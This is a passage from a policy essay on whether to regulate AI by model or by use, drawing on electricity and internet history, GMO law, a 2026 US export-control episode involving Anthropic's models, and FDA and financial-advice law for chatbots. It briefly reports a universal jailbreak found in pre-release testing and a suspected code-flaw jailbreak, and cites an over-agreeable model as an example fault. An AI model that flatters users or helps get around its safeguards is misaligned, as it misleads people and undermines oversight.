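Furman's sentence is true of appliances and specialised uses, but the grid, the local supply and the wiring have their own rules, which apply whatever the customer does with the power.

### The internet's coordinators and its special immunity

Engineers, rather than governments, organised the internet's shared layer. Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force has published the technical standards that let networks exchange data. ICANN, a non-profit company founded in 1998, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses, and did so under a contract with the US Commerce Department until 2016. Neither body has authority over what people do online. Compliance with their standards is voluntary, as it was on the grid before 2005, but the incentives are better. Unlike the Ohio utility, which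 cut off its neighbours, a network that ignores the standards mostly cuts itself off.

The most important American rule for the companies that built on this layer was an exemption from liability. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. A service that removed nothing would have faced less legal risk. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law. Section 230 is a horizontal rule that removes liability, and it applies equally to restaurant reviews, dating profiles and medical advice.

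Section 230, which Congress wrote for the internet, overrode the general law of defamation and gave entrepreneurs part of the freedom often credited for the internet's success. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should seldom write new laws for new technologies, because the general law of injury, contract and crime can already deal with them, and because new statutes tend to protect established companies and go out of date. He quotes a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, who attributed the internet's benefits to entrepreneurs' "freedom to experiment". Had Congress taken Dickinson's advice in 1996, other courts might have followed the Prodigy ruling.

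Courts are also a weak remedy for gradual harm, because a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a definite injury and a defendant who caused it. When a population slowly becomes less well informed, there is no such plaintiff or defendant.

### The law of the horse

In the same year, Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on cyberspace law that the field was no more a distinct subject than "the law of the horse". He argued that a teacher could assemble a course from cases about people who sold horses, raced them or were kicked by them, but students would learn more by studying general contract, property and injury law and applying it to horses. Easterbrook wanted lawyers to treat computer networks the same way. He also doubted that anyone understood the technology well enough to write good special rules for it.

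Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, answered him in 1999. He argued that the design of software controls behaviour online much as law does, and that its designers can change it. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer trying to buy pornography is a child, but someone running an early website could not, so the same age limit worked in a shop and failed online. A technical way to certify age might do more than a harsher penalty. If lawmakers ignored the design of software, the people who wrote the code would decide such questions instead.

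Both arguments apply to AI. Easterbrook's argument fits the ban on discrimination in lending, which already covers AI models, and today's advocates of use-based rules reason much as he did. Lessig's argument fits a choice that a developer makes once for every use. If a developer's training made a model too ready to agree with people, the same fault would appear in tutoring, health advice and customer service, and each sector's regulator would see it as a separate problem with a separate firm.

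Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, think Easterbrook's position fails for AI because AI is opaque, acts with some autonomy and creates risks for whole systems. They note that a customer-service chatbot may be fairly harmless until someone repurposes it for mental health advice. This example does not help their argument, because the danger comes from the use, and a rule about mental health advice could address it. Their argument is stronger for what they call structural risks, such as automation displacing workers and a few firms controlling AI infrastructure. Those risks do not belong to any one use, and it is hard to see which branch of general law would deal with them.

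### Data protection and online safety

European governments began passing general laws on personal data before most people had used a computer. The German state of Hesse passed one in 1970 and Sweden followed in 1973, mainly out of concern about large databases. The European Union adopted a common directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

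The United States regulated data privacy sector by sector, with separate statutes for credit reports, health records and children's data. The health privacy rules bind hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors. They may not cover a company that sells a mood-tracking app directly to the public, even if it holds equally sensitive information. The FTC can still act if the company deceives its users. But the health regulator could not close the rest of the gap by hiring more staff, because the statute specifies whom the rules cover.

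Laws on the social effects of platforms came much later. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and the wellbeing of children. These duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, almost 17 years after Facebook opened to the general public. They are unusual in explicitly covering slow harms, though the companies write their own assessments, subject to an outside audit. The UK passed its Online Safety Act in 2023.

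### Regulatory debt

In programming, technical debt is the extra work that quick fixes add to later changes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the idea to American technology policy in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, arguing that a government builds up regulatory debt when it stretches laws written for other industries and times to cover a new technology instead of passing suitable ones. AI developers gather training data from websites, social media and data brokers, rent computing from cloud companies, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never addressed the concentration and surveillance in those markets, so a law covering only a few AI developers would leave much of the problem untouched. In the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), Ramzanali says Congress should have passed a privacy law at least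 a decade ago, updated antitrust law, and dealt with social media's disinformation and harm to children as they arose.

Ramzanali and Lenhart give a recent example of a quick fix. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool for foreign trade, to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. They also doubt that AI companies could regulate themselves through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, because FINRA enforces federal statutes under the SEC's supervision. The history of the grid supports their doubt. NERC's designers borrowed heavily from the same securities model, but for 37 years no agency enforced the utilities' standards, and the blackout showed how ineffective those standards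 were.

The debt argument is weaker on what the missing laws would have achieved. Europe had general data protection law throughout the period, yet the same few American companies came to dominate search and social media there. Ramzanali himself says that the American government lacked "the capacity and desire to use long-standing laws". New laws alone would not supply either. The Regulatory Review's *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?* (2026) points to regulators who lack the expertise to monitor technology companies, and to companies that resist compliance because the rules threaten how they make money. Some of the debt is therefore a shortage of staff and will, which sector regulators could in principle fix under their present mandates.

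Defenders of light rules reply that early laws would have done more damage than late ones. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, cites Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Parliament did not repeal it until 1896. The article also argues that European regulators deterred investment in fibre and cable by applying rules for telephone monopolies to broadband. But by its own account, the United States avoided this only because unregulated cable companies were already competing with the telephone network. American growth therefore owed something to market structure as well as to regulators' restraint.

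Furman also says that Europe's more extensive AI rules have slowed its progress. The study he cites dates from 2019, before the EU's AI Act existed, and examines how the GDPR affected investment in technology start-ups. It is evidence that a horizontal rule can reduce investment, but it does not address AI rules in particular.

The two accounts are compatible. Light rules may have helped social media companies grow quickly and also left their effects on children unexamined for years. Choosing between early and late regulation would require comparing the harm from regulating too early with the harm from regulating too late, and a few well-chosen examples on either side are not enough to do that. Some agreement exists that the old boundaries between sectors no longer fit. AEI has little enthusiasm for new rules, but its *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*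 describes an "erosion of sectoral boundaries" and criticizes American agencies for still following "analog-era lines".

### Appliance or supply?

Sector regulators could manage electrical products partly because the current is so uniform. American sockets supply about 120 volts at 60 hertz year after year, so a manufacturer can test a toaster once and expect it to work the same way in every kitchen. The FDA can assess an electric scalpel without studying power stations. An AI developer, by contrast, may update the model inside a product from one month to the next, which can change what the product does. Furman's precedent would fit AI better if models were as constant as electric current, whose uniformity depends on common standards for the electricity supply.

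People who want rules for AI models can fairly point out that electricity's shared layer got its own regulators while sector regulators kept control of its uses. Only some of the reasons for that arrangement apply to AI. Commissions controlled prices because it made little sense to run several sets of wires down one street, whereas a hospital can choose among several AI developers. The grid needed mandatory standards because one company's neglect could black out another company's customers. A fault in one developer's model does not disable a competitor's, but it could disrupt thousands of firms that depend on the same model (a common-mode failure). The 2005 law is therefore a reasonable precedent for rules on the reliability and security of widely used models, but a poor one for rules on their social effects, because it does not cover how people use electricity.

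Slow harms from electricity long fell outside both kinds of regulation. In the mid-1930s, half a century after Edison opened his first power station in Manhattan, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because utilities expected little profit from long rural lines. Price controls did not get the lines built, and in 1935 the federal government began to finance them itself. Federal limits on smoke from power stations came only with the Clean Air Act of 1970, which Congress entrusted to an environmental regulator rather than the Federal Power Commission. The main exception is data protection in Europe, where legislators wrote early rules about personal data in general rather than any particular machine or industry. Regulators could later apply those rules to websites that nobody had foreseen in 1970.

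## What is the case for regulating AI use by use?

Laws on discrimination, fraud and professional negligence already cover much of what people do with AI, and extending them looks simpler than writing new laws for models. Wang and colleagues, researchers at Stanford, Microsoft, UCLA and Brown, give a thorough recent defence of this approach. They accept that general-purpose models can do serious harm, but they think a model is usually the wrong thing to regulate because nobody can tell from the model alone which harms its use will cause.

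### One model, many harms

Older, single-task AI systems raised similar concerns wherever institutions used them, so lawmakers could write one set of safeguards for all of them. Colorado did this in 2024 with a law that covered "high-risk" AI systems in many fields.

General-purpose models have no such common function. A children's story may contain something unsuitable for children, a legal brief may expose a client's secrets, and computer code may leave a program open to attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that these uses share no "regulatory objective", meaning a result that regulators want a rule to achieve. A single rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each use dangerous. For instance, a rule about the model's size would apply to both the lawyer's model and the programmer's without making the brief or the code any safer.

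Different harms also call for different expertise. Copyright lawyers have spent decades working out when one work copies another, whereas biosecurity officials restrict access to dangerous materials before anyone has misused them. Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI framework would overlook the people who know each field best. Some legislators have already confused different kinds of AI system. A bill in New Mexico would make developers disclose the "factors in the data" behind a system's outputs. A bank could do that for a credit score, but it makes little sense for a chatbot.

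This argument is weaker when a model has the same fault in every use, such as agreeing too readily with people. Wang and colleagues could answer that context still matters, because flattery is harmless in a birthday poem. But only the developer can retrain the model, and a schools inspectorate or a medical regulator usually has no power over the developer.

### Testing a model before anyone uses it

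Regulators who want evidence about an AI system usually ask for an evaluation. For a system that predicts which borrowers will default, this is fairly simple. The developer sets aside some past loans, has the system predict which ones defaulted, and counts the errors. The test uses the same task the system will do in practice, the range of possible inputs is limited, and a second evaluator with the same records should get the same result.

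A general-purpose model has no single task to be tested on, so evaluators use benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions, to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the link between these abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". A downstream firm can also change the results by adapting the model or wording its instructions differently. Even a perfect test of the model would not cover the organisation using it. A hospital wants to know whether its nurses will catch the model's mistakes, which depends on how busy they are and how much they trust it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.

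However, testing for an ability is easier than testing for a harm. Some abilities are fixed in training, before the model is put to any use. A model's ability to find and exploit a software flaw, for example, is the same whether a bank or a thief is using it. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards very broadly. No hospital or bank regulator would have had much reason to look for one. Such tests are less informative when they find nothing, because a model that fails to break into a network might succeed with better tools.

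Testing models before release is much less useful for gradual risks. No laboratory can establish in advance whether radiologists will lose their skills over ten years of working with a model, because that depends on how hospitals train and employ them. Wang and colleagues' doubts about evaluating models seem right for this kind of harm.

### Thresholds and genetically modified crops

Lawmakers who regulate models must define which models a law covers, and many do this by the amount of computing used in training. This is easy to measure, and a developer knows early whether a model will exceed the limit. But Wang and colleagues argue that it is a poor proxy for danger. A threshold can include a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computing and miss a misinformation bot that needs little. A threshold also becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance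 from less computing. Even supporters accept that a limit like SB 1047's 10²⁶ operations would need regular revision.

A technical definition also gives companies a reason to design around it. Wang and colleagues give the example of the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, a way of combining genetic material in the laboratory. Some seed producers instead used chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes, a method called mutagenesis, and kept the plants with useful traits. These crops fell outside the law, although they may be at least as risky as those it covered. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations".

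The crop example is strongest as an argument against rules about method. If European legislators had regulated new traits regardless of how breeders produced them, breeders could not have avoided the rules by switching to radiation. If a rule covers any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack, developers cannot escape it by training the model with less computing. Wang and colleagues class capability tests as technical proxies too, but a capability is much closer to the harm than the number of arithmetic steps used to train the model. Developers might still adjust a model to score just below the limit. Keeping the test secret makes that harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the limit is sensible.

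### When a technical rule is justified

Wang and colleagues do not reject technical rules altogether. They would accept one as a last resort, if it met three conditions:

1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it is attributable to the existence or configuration of the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

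Their model case is nuclear safety, where a meltdown is so severe and so hard to reverse that governments control the materials and the design of plants in advance. They think a similar argument applies to catastrophic misuse of AI, such as the creation of biological weapons. They also suggest that image generators might need built-in filters against fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can make such images in seconds and authorities struggle to remove them once they spread.

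The case that gradual risk meets the conditions is mixed. Use-based rules can be impractical for it, since millions of people may depend on a technology by the time the slow harm it causes is apparent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this common criticism of use-based rules but develop it only for catastrophes. It applies at least as well to slow harms, which give no clear signal to act. The word "demonstrably" is harder to satisfy, because showing that sector regulators cannot control a slow harm usually means letting them try for several years.

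It is even harder to show that AI caused a given harm. If junior lawyers write worse briefs in 2030 than in 2020, AI may be the cause, but so may remote work or changes in legal education. There is also little evidence so far of large effects on work. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported none. The effects of the over-agreeable model are easier to attribute, because a developer can compare two versions of it and trace the difference to training.

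Whether a rule's benefits outweigh its harms depends on the rule. A computing threshold would do nothing to preserve the lawyers' skills, so even a small harm would outweigh its benefit. On current evidence, then, most gradual risks fail at least one of the conditions. This is partly because the conditions require proof of severity and cause before a regulator acts, and such proof comes late when harms are slow.

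Failing the conditions would not show that sector regulators are enough. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators look at the "applications and consequences" of AI, and consequences can cross sectors. They also want regulators to follow the whole "risk chain", the steps that lead to a harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from an idea through genetic data and laboratory work to release, and a government can block it at several points, for instance by screening orders for biological materials. Use-based regulation does not require one regulator per industry, since a single authority could apply the rules across the whole economy, as data protection authorities do.

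### Electric motors and normal technology

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer with stakes in several AI start-ups, compares a model to an electric motor. *How should AI be regulated?* recounts his point that the same motor might go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He would regulate those products, not the motor. A manufacturer liable for every bomb that used its motors would have good reason to sell fewer motors to everyone else.

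Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar view in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They give the example of a phishing email that tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment. The email can read exactly like a normal request from a colleague, and the model that drafts it has no information about what the sender will attach. They argue that built-in safeguards therefore do little to stop determined criminals and can hinder honest users.

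Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present. The company aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect them quickly. These safeguards will not stop a well-funded intelligence service, but they may stop many ordinary criminals.

Ng's comparison works less well for a model's most dangerous abilities. A motor gives a bomb-maker rotation, which is easy to get elsewhere, but a model that finds unknown flaws in software gives would-be hackers expertise that most of them lack. In this respect the model is more like a steam boiler, which American states regulated as a component because it could explode in a factory as easily as on a ship. Models may resemble motors for most purposes and boilers for a few. In that case, the sensible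 policy would be to regulate by use in general and add model-level rules for specific abilities, which Wang and colleagues' own conditions allow.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), focuses more on how quickly AI will change society. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change how they work, and in fields such as medicine safety rules slow it further. If they are right, governments have time to adapt existing institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, and they oppose restricting access to powerful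 models.

This view is about adoption, so rapid progress in what models can do does not refute it. The evidence on adoption is mixed. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American businesses using AI rose by almost five percentage points, to about a quarter, in the five months to October 2026. If that pace continued, half would use it by about the end of 2028, which is fast for a general-purpose technology. But the executives' answers about jobs and productivity suggest that many firms that use AI have changed little else.

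For gradual risk, slow adoption helps only if somebody uses the time to measure what is happening. A technology that spreads over twenty years can change a profession even if no single year is bad. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as inequality, concentrated power and declining social trust matter far more than the catastrophes that dominate debate about AI safety. Anyone who accepts their account therefore has more reason to ask whether sector regulators can detect such gradual changes.

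### The free-market case

Some writers would go further and do almost nothing for now. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in *How should AI be regulated?*, asks, "What if the best AI policy is no AI policy?" Regulation slows development, and lawmakers who do not yet know what products people will build cannot know which rules would do more good than harm. Lee also criticized SB 1047 because he thought a company such as Facebook would stop releasing models for anyone to download if it could be liable after a stranger removed the safeguards. Small firms and researchers would then lose access to models they could not afford to train. Early rules have held back technologies before, such as road vehicles, which once had to follow a person carrying a red flag.

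The argument is persuasive for products whose faults a company can correct. It is less persuasive for downloadable models, because nobody can recall the copies after release. If such a model has a dangerous ability, the last good opportunity to act is before anyone has used it.

Markets can also fail to supply a remedy that everyone would like. *How should AI be regulated?* gives the example of students who use ChatGPT to write their essays. OpenAI could put a hidden watermark in the text so that teachers could detect it, but its customers might then move to a competitor without one, so no company has much reason to go first. The essay proposes that government bring the parties together to negotiate a shared standard, which it distinguishes from regulation in the usual sense. If students learn less because of such cheating, that is a gradual harm, and part of the remedy is a change to the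 models. An education regulator could tell schools to change their assignments, but it could not order AI companies to add a watermark.

### The American government's change of course

The American government tested the use-by-use position in 2026. It began the year in favour of sector regulators, but by June it was restricting individual models. The table lists the main steps and the kind of risk that seems to have driven each.

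| Month in 2026 | Step | Main reasons | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The White House asks Congress not to create an AI rulemaking body | Innovation and American competitiveness | Neither |
| June | The president orders a voluntary testing scheme for new models | Models' hacking ability | Event |
| June | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Possible misuse by foreign military intelligence | Event |
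| July | Officials consider a watchdog for frontier models | Cybersecurity, complaints from AI companies, Chinese competition | Event, with commercial pressure |
| August | The administration completes the testing scheme | Models' hacking ability | Event |
| September | The president dismisses the need for other guardrails, and AI companies sign a voluntary accord | A preference for cooperation over regulation | Neither |
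| October | The president creates an AI task force | American leadership in AI | Mostly neither |

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) asked Congress to rely on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. Much of the document follows use-based reasoning. For example, it said states should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. The administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, and it proposed no federal rulemaking body. This would have left little oversight of model training beyond national security agencies, which were to understand what frontier models could do and plan for any dangers.

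On 2 June the president signed the order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Cameron (2026) presented it as a sharp change in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Officials would develop a secret test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence. It did not mention computing thresholds, so it avoided one of Wang and colleagues' main objections.

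Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step "unprecedented". According to a Reuters report summarised in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), the department's letter cited possible exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers.

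Anthropic believed that a suspected jailbreak had prompted the letter. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but its account still illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point, because a defender and an attacker might make an identical request. It also suggests that the restriction was too narrow, because it stopped one company's models while similar abilities remained available elsewhere, and too broad, because hundreds of millions of people lost a product that most of them used for other things. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

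The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export law covers the "release" of a technology to a foreigner. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release. The department had also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, yet it restricted foreign nationals from all countries.

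This episode is evidence of a structural gap for event risk. Officials wanted to act and had the staff, but they had to use a trade law that may not have applied. Larger budgets would not have given bank or hospital regulators power over the release of Fable. Use-based criminal law already covered hacking, with or without AI, but a prosecutor in Washington can do little about a foreign intelligence service. The case therefore comes close to meeting Wang and colleagues' condition that use-based rules be impractical, although Anthropic would dispute that the risk was severe or specific to its models.

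By July the officials who had opposed a new rulemaking body were considering a watchdog. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for a watchdog modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. None of the reported reasons for it concerned gradual harms. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI companies wanted predictable rules after the restrictions on Anthropic and after OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request. The release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, added urgency.

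In August the administration finished its voluntary testing scheme but declined to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the scheme covered or what its thresholds were. Secrecy may keep developers from tailoring models to the test, though it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scheme is broad but shallow, as Wang and colleagues would expect.

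The president turned against further oversight in September, posting that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, takes the post as a warning about any new agency. He argues that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, so an AI regulator could not be independent. He prefers independent auditors who check companies against a written standard. But the same decision applies to existing agencies, so it is no reason to prefer sector regulators to a new one.

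Later that month AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, where the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it will consult consumers and religious organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The chairman and these groups could draw the force's attention to slower harms, but its stated purpose is mainly to keep America ahead.

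The March framework did include gradual concerns. The White House wanted to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres, and it asked Congress to require AI services likely to be used by children to reduce the risk of self-harm. On employment, it asked only for more federal study of how AI changes workers' tasks, along with training by "non-regulatory methods". Study is a reasonable response to a harm that may not occur, but no official received the power to act on the results. Within three months of publishing the framework, the same administration had withdrawn a commercial model over a suspected security flaw.

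## How does a general-purpose model escape a sector regulator's powers?

The case for regulating AI separately for each use assumes that some regulator has power over each one. That power often depends on a product's intended purpose, which is roughly the use its maker states. A scalpel's maker has to deal with a medical regulator and a kitchen knife's maker doesn't, because only the scalpel is sold as a medical tool. This rule works well for products with a narrow use, since a company that wants to sell scalpels to surgeons has to say what they are for. But the maker of a general chatbot can attract millions of people who want medical advice without stating a medical purpose.

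### Whose intention counts

American law defines a medical device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress has excluded some software, such as programs for hospital administration or for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes another exclusion, for software that makes recommendations to health professionals who can review the reasons for themselves. That exclusion does not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly.

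In the United States, the maker's own description is not conclusive. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) says the agency looks for the "objective intent" of the people responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements are evidence of that intent, as are the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

European law gives more weight to what the manufacturer says. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software "intended by the manufacturer" for a medical purpose, and it defines that purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in its clinical evaluation. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered equipment for recording brain activity sold by a Dutch company, BioSemi. A competitor argued that the equipment needed certification as a medical device. The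 court held that equipment measuring a human bodily function does not need this certification if the manufacturer did not intend it for medical use. The court was applying an earlier directive, but the current regulation also depends on the manufacturer's intention. A European regulator can still disregard a disclaimer that the company's advertising contradicts.

### One model in two products

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company's count includes questions about diet and exercise. Reported use was lower but still substantial in a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which about one adult in six said they used a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

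ChatGPT Health lets people upload their medical records and ask what their test results mean. OpenAI's website says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" (quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, 2026).

Suppose someone photographs a mole that has changed shape and asks two products whether it could be cancer. One is a general chatbot with a disclaimer like OpenAI's, and the other is an app its maker sells for spotting skin cancer. Both run on the same model and reply that the mole looks suspicious and that a dermatologist should examine it soon, but device law treats the two products very differently.

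| | General chatbot | Skin cancer app |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | General assistance, with a disclaimer about diagnosis | Identifying possible skin cancers |
| American device law | Unsettled | A device |
| EU device law | Probably not a device, unless the maker's own materials suggest a medical purpose | A device |
| Evidence that device law requires before sale | None while it stays outside the law | Performance on the stated task |
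| Duty to report injuries to the device regulator | None while it stays outside the law | Yes |
| Changes to the model | The developer decides | The app's maker must assess them and may need a new authorisation |

In the United States, the app's maker would probably need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. The route would depend on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market. The maker would have to test the app on moles whose diagnosis doctors had confirmed, while the chatbot's developer could release the chatbot without any such test. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, because a firm that openly promises to detect cancer takes on costs that a more general competitor avoids.

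The chatbot's answer looks a lot like something the FDA regulates. The agency lists products that give patients "patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendations" among those it means to oversee. But the law classifies a product by its intended purpose, not by each answer it produces, and with generative AI the purpose has become a weaker guide to the answers. The FDA generally leaves low-risk apps alone, such as one that looks up whether a herb interacts with a drug. A generative version with the same stated purpose might also suggest a different combination, which is treatment advice. Likewise, a program for summarising consultations might add a diagnosis that the doctor never made.

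### Could the FDA act already?

An essay by two students at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argues that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device. OpenAI knows that people ask its models about their health, and the essay treats the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis as a deliberate design choice. The FDA can consider both when it determines intent.

The argument about safeguards is too broad, because it would also cover search engines, which let people look up their symptoms. A company's knowledge of how people use its product is also limited evidence of what the company intends. For devices the FDA has already authorised, its rules say that a company does not intend a new use merely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way. But the case is stronger against ChatGPT Health than against ordinary ChatGPT, because a product that has "health" in its name and accepts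 medical records is plainly for people with medical questions.

In 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, that its blood-pressure feature was a medical device even though the company presented it as a wellness tool. According to Mondaq's *FDA relaxes restrictions over wearables and AI decision making tools*, the warning left the industry confused about which claims were acceptable. In January 2026 the agency issued new guidance that keeps low-risk wellness products outside device law if their makers do not claim that the products diagnose or treat disease. The agency also loosened its policy on software for clinicians. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically counted as a device.

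In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposed judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this does not settle which products are devices. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

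Lobbyists soon took positions on the open question. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include AI developers, asked the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the statutory definition. The FDA may take years to decide. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance several years later.

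Few companies have tried to bring generative AI through the existing process. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used it "in a regulated way". That may be slightly out of date, because in June a company called UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes tool, which talks to patients through a language model. But IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM medical device* explains that a doctor, not the model, sets the instructions for insulin doses. UpDoc seems to have got clearance by limiting its model to a narrow job, and a chatbot limited in that way would no longer be general-purpose.

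The FDA has a plausible legal basis for acting against the most health-specific chatbots but has not used it, so the gap in American regulation is at least partly due to a lack of will.

### When is a chatbot a financial adviser?

Financial law depends less on a product's purpose than on who is giving advice and to whom. EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about particular financial instruments. Telling people to pay off their credit cards before they invest is general guidance, but telling a client that, at 58, she should sell her shares and buy a particular bond fund is advice, and a firm that gives it professionally needs a licence. The main American statute covers people who advise others on securities for compensation, but it exempts publishers. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave all readers the same impersonal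 advice.

A bank is responsible for what its chatbot recommends, such as a bond fund, even if another company built the model. If a general chatbot makes the same recommendation, its developer probably has no licence and does not think of itself as an adviser. The publishers' exemption fits the developer poorly, because the recommendation is personal and the user may be paying a subscription. But a company that sells a general assistant may not be in the business of investment advice, and courts have hardly tested the question.

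A disclaimer should protect the developer less here than in device law, since a regulator can look at what the chatbot told the customer. Financial regulators may therefore be able to clarify the boundary by bringing a case under existing law. They would still have no reason to object to general guidance, however heavily people relied on it.

### The developer behind the bank

Even a regulator with clear power over how a model is used may have none over the company that made it. A bank supervisor can ask a bank how it tested a model and what it would do if the service stopped, and can order the bank to stop using the model. But the supervisor learns only what the bank can find out, and banks often know little about the AI they buy.

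In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers accounted for 39 per cent of firms' AI systems, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated most important, the share was 53 per cent. Twenty-four per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they got from other companies, against 77 per cent for systems they had developed themselves. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

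American medical device law covers components, but the FDA says that developers generally do not intend general-purpose models for medical use, so the model inside a device is usually not a device itself. The manufacturer is responsible for the finished product but may not know how the developer trained the model or when the next update is due.

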